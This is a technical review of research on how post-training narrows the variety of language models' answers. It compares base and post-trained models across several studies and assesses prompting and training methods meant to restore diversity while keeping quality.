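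Part of the rise in the word count may come from base models repeating themselves, because a phrase that recurs within one story lowers the count just as a phrase shared by two stories does. Logical diversity hardly changed, going from 1.16 to 1.12, but this measure is of little use for fiction, because two stories with the same plot and different characters needn't imply or contradict each other.

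### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3 suits this kind of study because its developers published the model after each stage of post-training, along with the training data. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions, all with seven billion parameters. One is the base model, and the others belong to three lines:

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
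- **Instruct** answers directly. Its training started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO and RLVR followed here too.
- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, programming, following instructions or a general mixture.

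The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They removed the reasoning text before measuring, so the results cover only the final answers. The figures below are changes in embedding distance as percentages of the base model's distance.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Variety retained |
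|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance across the tasks was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened in supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues suggest this happened because two teachers cover too narrow a range of answers. That fits the rule that a model with the lowest fine-tuning loss reproduces the mix of answers in its examples. DPO then removed 4 more points from Think but 23 from Instruct, which still had more variety to lose.

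Instruct's second round of fine-tuning also changed the subjects and the format of the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. And because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, its 38% loss is the net result of two rounds. The model lost 62% in the first and regained 24 points in the second. Broader examples can apparently restore some variety, but how much a model would lose if it were fine-tuned on them first is unknown.

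RL-Zero's 93% comes with much smaller gains in quality than Think made. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the base model got 56% right in one try, the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, and Think 93%. Judges preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, but RL-Zero's in only about half. Training that changes a model little is also likely to remove little of its variety. One RL-Zero model trained longer on programming improved from under 2% to 67% on HumanEval, and its answers still differed from each other as much as the base model's did. But its correct programs were less varied, with a distance of 0.07 between them, compared with 0.12 for the base model's.

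The results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On questions about contested values from the PRISM dataset, Think and Instruct each kept only 22% of the base model's variety. On one news summary task, Think kept 20% and Instruct kept 18%. On GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's variety by 21 points, and RLVR then lowered it by 37 points.

The comparison is fair in that every model used the same temperature, but that temperature was lower than the 1 that the base model's developers recommend. Karouzos and colleagues tested the base model at 1 and found that the lower temperature had reduced its embedding distance by about 11%, far less than the losses in the table. They studied only one size of one model family. Some test questions also overlapped with the post-training data, most of all on HumanEval, but tasks with almost no overlap showed the same pattern.

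### Switching off the reasoning

Think's answers might be alike because its reasoning leads to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. The table gives the embedding distance for some of the tasks.

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
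| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Summaries of news (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Summaries of news (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| Summaries of forum posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |

The paper concludes that skipping the reasoning recovers no variety and that the collapse is in the model's weights. This holds for mathematics and contested values, but not for summaries. For forum posts, skipping the reasoning recovered 84% of the lost distance.

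The more varied summaries were also much worse. When an AI judge compared Think's summaries with reference summaries, removing the reasoning lowered Think's win rate from 38% to 13% on forum posts and from 98% to 50% on CNN/DailyMail. Some of the recovered variety therefore probably consists of mistakes. The models had also never learned to answer with an empty reasoning section, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained to answer directly would behave.

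### Variety and voting

Lost variety matters in practice if it makes repeated sampling less useful. On GSM8K, a majority vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the small gain to near-identical answers, but Think had almost no room to improve. It was already right 93% of the time, and no model solved more than 97% of the problems even once in 16 tries.

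Comparing two models of equal accuracy is more informative. On a set of algebra problems, Think without reasoning and the RL-Zero model for mathematics both got about 49% right in one try. The vote raised Think's accuracy by 7 points and RL-Zero's by 15. RL-Zero's correct answers were also about twice as far apart as Think's.

The vote counts only final results, so the distance between correct answers probably isn't what helped it. Voting improves accuracy when a model gets a problem right on some tries and makes different mistakes on the others, but not when it gets each problem either always right or always wrong. In 16 tries, RL-Zero solved 79% of the algebra problems at least once and Think without reasoning solved 68%, so RL-Zero's successes were spread over more problems.

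Variety also matters when a test can identify a correct answer among several tries. On HumanEval, Think solved 88% of the problems with one try, compared with 81% for Instruct. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 tries was correct, Instruct scored 98% and Think 96%.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the loss of variety amplified the error. But accuracy fell by 1.4 points for the base model and 1.7 for Think, so most of the harm must come from wrong answers that were already common before post-training.

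### Variety that disappears with the errors

Like entropy, the average distance between answers can fall just because more of them are right. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are right, the right ones are 0.1 apart from each other, and every pair that includes a wrong answer is 0.3 apart. The average distance is then 0.25. If training replaces the wrong answers with right ones of the same kind, the average falls to 0.1, although the right answers are as varied as before.

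Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured the distance twice on tasks with checkable answers, once for all answers and once for only the correct ones. Dividing the fall in distance for correct answers by the fall for all answers gives the share of the loss of variety that remains when errors are excluded. The shares here are calculated from their figures for the base model and the final Instruct model.

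| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
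| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different shares: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP, it reports that 38% of the loss is real narrowing, but the distances it gives work out to 62%, so the text probably swaps the two parts of the loss.

The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 tries, so the distance between its correct programs is measured on at most about 23 problems, while Instruct's is measured on nearly all of them. Another of the paper's tables puts the base model's average accuracy on HumanEval at 18%, which is impossible if it solved only 14% of the problems at all. Every task has this imbalance to some degree, because each model is measured only on the problems it can solve. Comparing the two models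 only on problems that both solve at least twice would remove the imbalance.

Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of programs. They used software to turn each program into a tree of operations, then measured the share of small subtrees that two programs don't have in common. Among correct MBPP programs, this share fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval it was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 for Think. So the narrowing on MBPP affected how the programs work as well as how they look, while variety on HumanEval again changed little.

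### One balanced answer or many one-sided ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that losing much of this variety doesn't hurt users. They say post-training removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers, and combines information that a base model would spread over several answers into one longer answer. The title refers to two ways a model can represent different views: with distributional pluralism, it gives each view in some of its answers, while with Overton pluralism, it presents the range of reasonable views in every answer.

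To compare models on this point, they labelled each answer to a question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Suppose a base model argues for a policy in half its answers and against it in the other half, while its post-trained version always presents both sides. Sixteen answers from the post-trained model will be nearly identical, so their Vendi Score will be close to 1. But someone who reads only one answer will learn more from the post-trained model, because that answer covers both sides.

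The Olmo 3 results partly support this argument. Errors account for a third or more of the lost variety in most of the tasks with checkable answers, and those errors aren't worth restoring. But most of the lost variety on IFEval, and well over half in mathematics, was among correct answers. Removing errors can't explain that part, because the answers were correct both before and after post-training.

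The logical diversity of Instruct's answers to PRISM questions, which concern contested values, fell from 1.09 to 0.95, so the answers contradicted each other less often. That would happen if every answer presented both sides or if every answer took the same side. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine from their measures which views disappeared. To find out, someone would have to list the arguments in each answer, then compare how many a single answer covers with how many all 16 cover together.

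The argument is weakest for creative work, because a story can't have ten plots at once the way an essay can present two opinions. The argument also applies to only one reader at a time. If millions of people receive the same balanced answer, they will all miss the arguments it leaves out.

### Larger models after post-training

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models and found that all of them gave much less varied answers than human writers. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family, even though larger models know more.

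NoveltyBench counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to requests such as "Roll a make-believe 20-sided die". *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that NoveltyBench's developers had people label 1,100 pairs of answers and then sorted each model's answers into groups of equivalents. Ten versions of one joke count as a single answer. NoveltyBench also combines variety with quality, and its scoring is based on a hypothetical user who, after each answer, asks for another with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, the third answer counts 64% as much as the first.

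In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested whether size itself was responsible by comparing base models with their official post-trained versions. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". Another language model gave each story one-word labels for eight features, such as location, genre and the main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels.

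Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied stories, so the gap between base and post-trained models grew with size. Asking a post-trained model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one reply, increased variety but didn't close the gap. Variety still fell with size under these prompts, except that Llama's stayed roughly constant across model sizes when it wrote several stories at once.

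Springer and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely a model fits its post-training examples. Among the models they fine-tuned, those with lower loss on held-out examples wrote less varied stories, as did those trained on more examples. If the examples cover a narrow range of content, a model that fits them better will also produce a narrower range, and large models fit them best. They propose annotation-anchored training as a remedy.

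The two models in each pair share the same pre-training data and network design, so post-training is the likely cause of the gap. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because companies may post-train their small and large models differently. Small models also make more mistakes, and stories that wander off their subject increase the entropy of the labels.

### Similarity within and between chatbots

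Most people use models whose developers publish neither the base model nor the training data. Researchers can still measure how similar these models' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. For 100 of these, they drew 50 answers from each model at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25.

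A model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Asking a second chatbot may therefore add less variety than a user hopes.

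These figures are hard to judge without knowing how similar good, varied answers to the same request would be. Answers to different requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this shows only the scale of the measure. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, even if their ideas differ.

For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But the lowest average similarities between different models, about 0.71, are no higher than is typical for answers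 with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the answers in two dimensions and seen two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 750 answers from 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Two dimensions captured at most 41% of the variation among these answers.

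| Comparison | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original models, and weavers in 3.3%. Describing the answers as two groups was therefore wrong, but they were, if anything, more concentrated than that description suggested. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

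The rarer metaphors show that the models can produce something other than a river without further training, but most of these rarer metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one answer. Among the answers with a single metaphor, 85% used a river.

### Chatbots compared with a web search

The similarity of two answers is a poor measure of how much information they contain. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted factual claims instead in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They gave 27 models 200 different prompts on each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons or K-pop, and collected 1.7 million answers. They used a language model to split the answers into 70 million claims, and software to group claims that implied each other.

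Their measure, Hill–Shannon diversity, is an effective number of claims, calculated as e raised to the power of the entropy of these groups. If a model makes 1,000 claims equally often, the score is 1,000. The score is lower if it makes some more often than others.

Drawing the same number of claims from every model would underestimate the variety of the most varied models, because more of their rare claims would still be missing. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each model's distribution their sample covered. If 200 of 1,000 claims have appeared only once, the next claim has an estimated 20% chance of being new, so the sample covers about 80% of the distribution. They then reduced the larger samples until all the samples had equal coverage.

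GPT-5, the most varied model, had an average score of 2,621. The top 40 pages of a Google search for each topic scored 3,110, or 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and puts GPT-5 at least 18.7% below Google, but the paper's figures put it about 16% below. The true gap may be larger, because the search results covered less of their distribution than the models' answers did.

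Letting a model consult search results raised its score by about 650 from an average near 940. Newer models scored higher than older ones in every family except Qwen. Small models scored higher than medium ones, and large models scored lower, as in NoveltyBench. For topics tied to particular countries, the answers matched English Wikipedia more than the local-language edition in five of the eight countries tested, and no country clearly showed the reverse.

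The rise over time is consistent with the high similarities in *Artificial Hivemind*. A long answer that makes 50 different claims adds to the variety that Wright and colleagues measure, even if every other answer makes the same 50. The embedding distance between those answers would be close to zero. Some of the progress since 2022 may therefore be the kind that Lake, Choi and Durrett describe, in which each answer contains more information.

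The comparison with a web search also applies more to large groups of users than to individuals, because few people read 40 pages on a topic or send a chatbot 200 prompts about it. Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true or relevant, so some of the web's extra variety may be misinformation.

### What similar answers reveal about the cause

Neither *Artificial Hivemind* nor the Copenhagen study compares chatbots with their base models, so neither can show that post-training made the answers alike. People have compared time to a river for centuries, and a base model with the right probabilities would often do the same. A model could also score low against a web search because of gaps in what it learned in pre-training.

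The paired comparisons by Springer and colleagues and the Olmo 3 study are better evidence about cause, because they start with a base model and measure what changed. They cover three families of open models. Only the developers of the leading commercial chatbots can test directly whether those models lost as much variety.

Similarity between models from different companies has more possible causes. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared sources of data and training on text that other models wrote, but say the causes remain unclear. Companies may also train on similar human preferences. If base models from different companies already gave similar answers to the same openings, shared pre-training data would be the likely explanation. If the similarity appeared only after supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning, researchers could look for the cause in the examples and judgements used at that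 stage.

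## Restoring variety while keeping quality

How much variety is useful depends on the task. Someone who asks which Spanish-speaking country is the largest wants the same answer every time. A novelist looking for plots wants many good ones, and a researcher simulating a survey wants each opinion to appear as often as people hold it. Anyone trying to reverse diversity collapse has to choose between these aims first, because a method that helps with one can hurt another.

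### One right answer, many good ones or a faithful spread

Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time. If only A is correct, the model should always give A. If both are good and the user wants to see the range, an even split is best. If the model is meant to represent a population in which 80% of people say A, its probabilities are already right. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change the split to 94% and 6%, which helps in the first case but makes the other two worse. Raising it to 2 would change the split to 67% and 33%, which helps in the second case but makes the first and third worse.

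*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types and defines what counts as a meaningful difference for each. The table lists five of the types.

| Request | What should vary |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country | The country |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the answer |
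| Tell me a riddle | The creative elements, such as theme and tone |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The point of view |

One study compared general requests for different answers with specific instructions that name what should vary. For the specific instructions, the model first classifies the question, then gets an instruction written for that type. When asked for five answers to a question with only one correct answer, models given general requests or run at high temperatures produced about two different answers, so at least one was wrong. With the specific instructions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet kept to a single answer. On mathematics problems, the general requests did not produce different methods, while the specific instructions produced two or three.

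This depends on correctly identifying the type of request, which the commercial models did about 85% of the time and the smaller open models only about half the time.

Jain and colleagues also argue that variety and quality seem to conflict partly because of poor measures. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a reward model, quality scores fell sharply as variety increased. When AI judges used definitions and checklists suited to each task, the drop was small. A reward model that has learned people's preference for familiar text would give lower scores to unusual answers even if they were just as good, which could explain part of the difference.

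### Asking for several answers in one reply

If a user asks a chat model for five different jokes about coffee in one reply, the model writes each joke with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Asking for "another one" afterwards works the same way. Post-training helps because it teaches models to follow instructions, including instructions to vary their answers.

Long lists tend to get worse or repeat themselves towards the end. With short lists, a model may produce nearly the same five jokes in every fresh chat, yet the average distance between answers stays high. Suppose a model writes six identical lists of five unrelated jokes. Of the 435 pairs among these 30 jokes, 360 are unrelated, so the average distance is 83% of what 30 unrelated jokes would score, even though only five of the jokes are distinct.

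In brainstorming, the model first proposes an idea, such as a setting and a conflict, and then writes the story. This shifts the variation from wording to content, but the ideas still come from the post-trained model, which may keep proposing the same few. A simple improvement is to ask for a list of ideas, pick one with a random number generator and have the model write only that one.

Raising the temperature is a poor way to restore variety. In a test with GPT-4o, *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 990 ideas into categories and found 22 categories at temperature 1 and 23 at 1.5. At temperature 2, the text was often garbled.

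### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues, whose account of typicality bias appeared earlier, also proposed a prompt called Verbalized Sampling. It asks for several answers and a probability for each. A user might write:

> Give me five short stories about a bear, each with the probability that you would have written it. Pick them at random from your less likely stories, with no probability above 0.10.

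The user can leave out the last sentence to ask for stories from the whole range instead of just the tail. They can then keep all five stories or draw one.

Their explanation is that a post-trained model still gives its most typical reply, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set. That set can resemble what the model learned in pre-training. In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, the prompt raised the embedding distance between answers to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary requests. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

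| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list accounts for 93% of the improvement on jokes, but nearly all the improvement on stories came from adding the probabilities.

The variety was also useful for training other models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems with each kind of prompt, then trained small models on them. The small models averaged 32.8% on three tests before this training. Their average fell to 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling.

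Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from Verbalized Sampling as smaller ones. Quality fell somewhat with both plain lists and the basic form of the method, though less in the larger models.

### Independent tests of the prompt

Later comparisons have been less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the prompt on simple questions with many correct answers and measured what percentage of the correct answers a model had covered after giving 100 answers.

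| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list, in the user's message | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| With probabilities, in the user's message | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| Plain list, in the system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| With probabilities, in the system prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Zhang and colleagues put their instructions in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. For GPT-4o, moving the request to the user's message made far more difference than adding probabilities, which helped slightly in one position and hurt in the other.

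In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that plain lists often beat every existing method they tried, including Verbalized Sampling. They suspect this is because they tuned the number of answers per list and drew up to 512 answers per prompt, while earlier work drew about 8 to 32. The example of the six identical lists suggests why the number of answers drawn per prompt matters. Repeating a list lowers the average distance between answers only a little, but the Vendi Score, which Geng and colleagues used, stays at five in that example however many times the model repeats the list.

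A user should therefore try a plain list first and add probabilities only if they improve the results on the task at hand.

### Whether the stated probabilities mean anything

The number beside a story indicates, at best, how common that kind of story is. It can't be the probability of the story's text, because a single typical sentence has a probability of around 1 in 2 × 10²¹ by the earlier estimate, and a whole story can't then have a probability of 0.08.

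For short answers, the probabilities a model states can be informative. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and compared the average over ten trials with how often each state's name appears in a large body of web text. The KL divergence was only 0.12. When they asked for one state at a time, the model mostly named a few states, such as California and Texas, so its stated probabilities matched the web text more closely than its samples did. But how often a name appears in web text is a poor measure of, for example, where Americans live or which state they would name if asked.

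The evidence on the accuracy of stated probabilities in other settings is mixed. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and others in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. It also cites a test by Tian and others in which asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities made its stated confidence more accurate on two sets of questions and less accurate on a third. On a different task, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that the frequencies of repeated samples were more accurate than stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, but not for GPT-5.4-nano.

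A model's stated probabilities can help control variety even when they are inaccurate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, variety increased as Zhang and colleagues lowered the highest probability the prompt allowed. This is useful for generating unusual stories but not for simulating a population, because the prompt deliberately excludes the most common answers, and five answers with probabilities below 0.10 each cover less than half of any distribution.

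To simulate a population, a user can ask the model for the full range of answers with their probabilities, compare those probabilities with real data, and sample answers in proportion to them. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in simulated conversations about giving to charity. At each turn the model proposed several replies with probabilities, and software picked one. The simulated donations were closer to those of real people than with ordinary prompting. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on the human conversations.

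### Rolling the dice outside the model

A post-trained model can list many options even when it would nearly always choose the same one. Geng and colleagues use this in a method they call Gacha Decoding, after Japanese vending machines that dispense random toys:

1. The model names the decisions that will shape the answer, such as a story's setting and narrator.
2. It lists distinct options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one, with equal chances for all.
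3. It lists options for the next decision in light of the choices so far, and the generator picks again.
4. After the last decision, the model proposes several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the answer.

Five options at each of four decisions make 625 combinations. If the model chose for itself and gave one option 60% of the probability and the others 10% each, the effective number of options would be about 3.4 per decision, or about 136 combinations in total. When Geng and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 make its own "random" choices, it favoured options in the middle of each list, and the Vendi Score for open-ended chat requests fell from 10.6 to 5.3. Listing complete plans and picking one at random scored 7.6. The scores are based only on answers that an AI judge rated at more than 95% of the average quality of ordinary answers to the same prompt.

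Gacha Decoding produced more varied answers with models that were better at following instructions, whereas the variety of ordinary samples mostly fell or stayed flat. About 55 answers from Gacha Decoding were as varied as 256 from plain lists, but each of those 55 takes many requests to the model, so the method reduces computing time by less than it reduces the number of answers.

The method is also unsuitable for showing how common different views are, because it gives each one an equal chance. The software is as likely to pick an opinion held by 1% of people as one held by 60%. Someone who knows the real proportions can have the software use them instead.

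### Training a model to plan from its pre-training

Annotation-anchored training, proposed by Springer and colleagues, tries to keep a model's answers to ordinary requests varied by separating what an answer is about from how the model writes it:

P(answer | prompt) = the sum over all plans z of R(z | prompt) × Q(answer | prompt, z)

R is the distribution of plans that the model learned in pre-training, and Q is the way of writing that it learned in post-training. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both, so the model picks up the examples' narrow range of subjects as well as their style.

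To keep R unchanged, the developers put short tags, such as a topic, a location and names, in front of each passage of the pre-training text. Each fine-tuning example contains a prompt, tags and an answer, but the loss almost always excludes the tags. The model therefore learns to write good answers for given tags, with little pressure to change which tags it produces. In use, it writes tags first, then an answer that follows them. One test story began with tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein.

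Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes and measured the average entropy of labels describing the models' stories. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

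The headline claim of six times less collapse comes from the largest model. For the other two models, collapse was 3.7 and 2.3 times smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning. General ability hardly changed, with the 2.5-billion-parameter model averaging 62.3% on nine standard tests with the method and 62.4% without it.

The method worked only when the model had seen tags in pre-training and wrote them before answering, so developers can't easily add it to a finished model. The models were also small and were post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning or reinforcement learning could still lead a model to use a narrower range of tags, or to write similar answers regardless of the tags.

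### Rewarding rare good answers

At best, reinforcement learning leaves the odds between equally good answers unchanged, and it can make them more uneven. A developer can correct this by changing the reward.

MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), from GX-Chen and colleagues, takes a common good answer as an anchor and gives rarer good answers a bonus that cancels their disadvantage in the reference model:

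bonus = β × ln [π_ref(anchor) ÷ π_ref(answer)]

In the earlier example, a model used a standard method 20% of the time and an elegant one 0.2% of the time. At β = 0.1, ordinary training kept the odds at 100 to 1. MARA adds 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46 to the reward for the elegant method, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

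The bonus works well only if the check that decides which answers get it is reliable. If a faulty answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 passes the check, it gets a bonus of 0.76 and becomes as common as the two correct methods. Ordinary training would have left it 2,000 times rarer than the standard method. The formula also evens out the probabilities of individual texts rather than methods, so a method that can be worded in ten times as many ways can end up with ten times the probability.

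Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each answer's reward by the answer's probability, which removes the extra push that common answers get in training. In the earlier example with correct answers A at 50% and B at 30%, ordinary training raises A's score at a rate of 0.10 and B's at 0.06. With the scaling, A's score does not change while B's rises at a rate of 0.4, and the two answers end up equally likely.

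In general, this training leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. That works well when answers are either right or wrong, but with graded rewards, mediocre answers can get most of the probability. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones each have a reward of 0.5, the excellent answer gets only about 2% of the probability. Sinha and colleagues report less collapse with equal or better performance on reasoning and molecule design.

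The choice of examples in preference tuning can favour rare answers. Diverse Preference Optimization, a 2025 method that Jain and colleagues cite, samples several answers to a prompt and scores their quality. It then uses the rarest of the good answers as the preferred example and the most common of the poor ones as the rejected example.

Other methods combine quality and variety in one reward, which can favor bad answers over good ones unless there is a minimum standard for quality. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If seven of eight metaphors for time compare it to a river, and each has quality 0.9, each gets a reward of 0.9 × 1/7 ≈ 0.13. If the eighth compares time to a pickpocket and has quality 0.7, it gets 0.7, as intended. But a senseless eighth metaphor of quality 0.2 would get 0.2, which is also more than each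 river metaphor gets.

DARLING, another method of this kind, uses the same measure of variety for every task. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced that measure with judges that account for the type of request. The trained model then gave more varied answers where variety was useful and could limit variety on questions with one right answer.

### Training on whole distributions

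None of these rewards teaches a model how often people hold each view. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes base models on distributions instead of single ideal answers. Its data cover more than 90 tasks, including survey answers, poems in a given form and random draws from known distributions.

Each training text describes a task and then lists, in random order, many outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to a survey. The loss counts only the outputs. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over every output that fits the description, then adjusting its predictions as more outputs appear. Training makes a single pass through the data to prevent memorization.

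The results show that accuracy can be a misleading measure when the aim is to reproduce the spread of people's answers. The figures below are for Gemma 3 12B predicting individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

| Version | Most likely answer correct | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.1% | 1.50 |
| Google's post-trained model | 40.4% | 4.10 |
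| Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 1.36 |

The post-trained model guessed almost as well as the others, but it was far too confident. Its loss corresponds to giving the person's real answer a probability of about 2%, compared with 22% for the base model and 26% after Spectrum Tuning. Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 such comparisons on unfamiliar tasks, usually with about the same accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues' model is a tool for simulating people or generating data, not a replacement for a chatbot, because they didn't train it for conversation.

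Developers can also train for randomness directly. If a prompt asks for a random whole number from 1 to 10 and the model writes one digit at a time, the first digit should be 1 20% of the time, because both 1 and 10 start with it. After a 1, the model should stop half the time and write 0 the other half. Developers can use these exact probabilities as training targets or train the model on many random draws. This training can carry over to requests for a random weekday or city, but it can also make models worse at school mathematics.

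### Combining a base model with its post-trained version

Someone with both versions of an open model can use the base model for variety and the post-trained one for quality, but averaging their next-token probabilities brings back the base model's mistakes. If the base model puts 1% of its probability on unsuitable tokens and has a 30% weight in the average, a 200-token answer has only a 55% chance of avoiding them all. If the base model instead writes only a ten-token premise and the post-trained model writes the rest, the premise has a 90% chance of containing no unsuitable tokens, and discarding a bad one wastes only ten tokens.

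Another approach, from *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), restores some of a post-trained model's layers (the successive stages of its network) to their state before post-training. On questions with many correct answers, it produced the most variety of the methods compared in all three model families, and nearly all the answers were still correct. Restoring the same number of layers at the very start or end of the network worked less well. The advantage remained when every model used Verbalized Sampling, so the gains from changing the network and changing the prompt can add up.

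### Whether a prompt can undo the loss

Karouzos and colleagues concluded from the Olmo 3 models that changes made when a model is used can't make up for lost variety. But Zhang and colleagues reported large gains in variety from a prompt alone, and Springer and colleagues found that prompts help but don't close the gap with the base model.

The first two papers both measure average embedding distance, so the choice of measure doesn't explain why they disagree, but they tested different interventions. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning but never asked for several answers or for probabilities. Their experiments support the claim that the cause is in the network, but don't rule out a prompt that gets around it.

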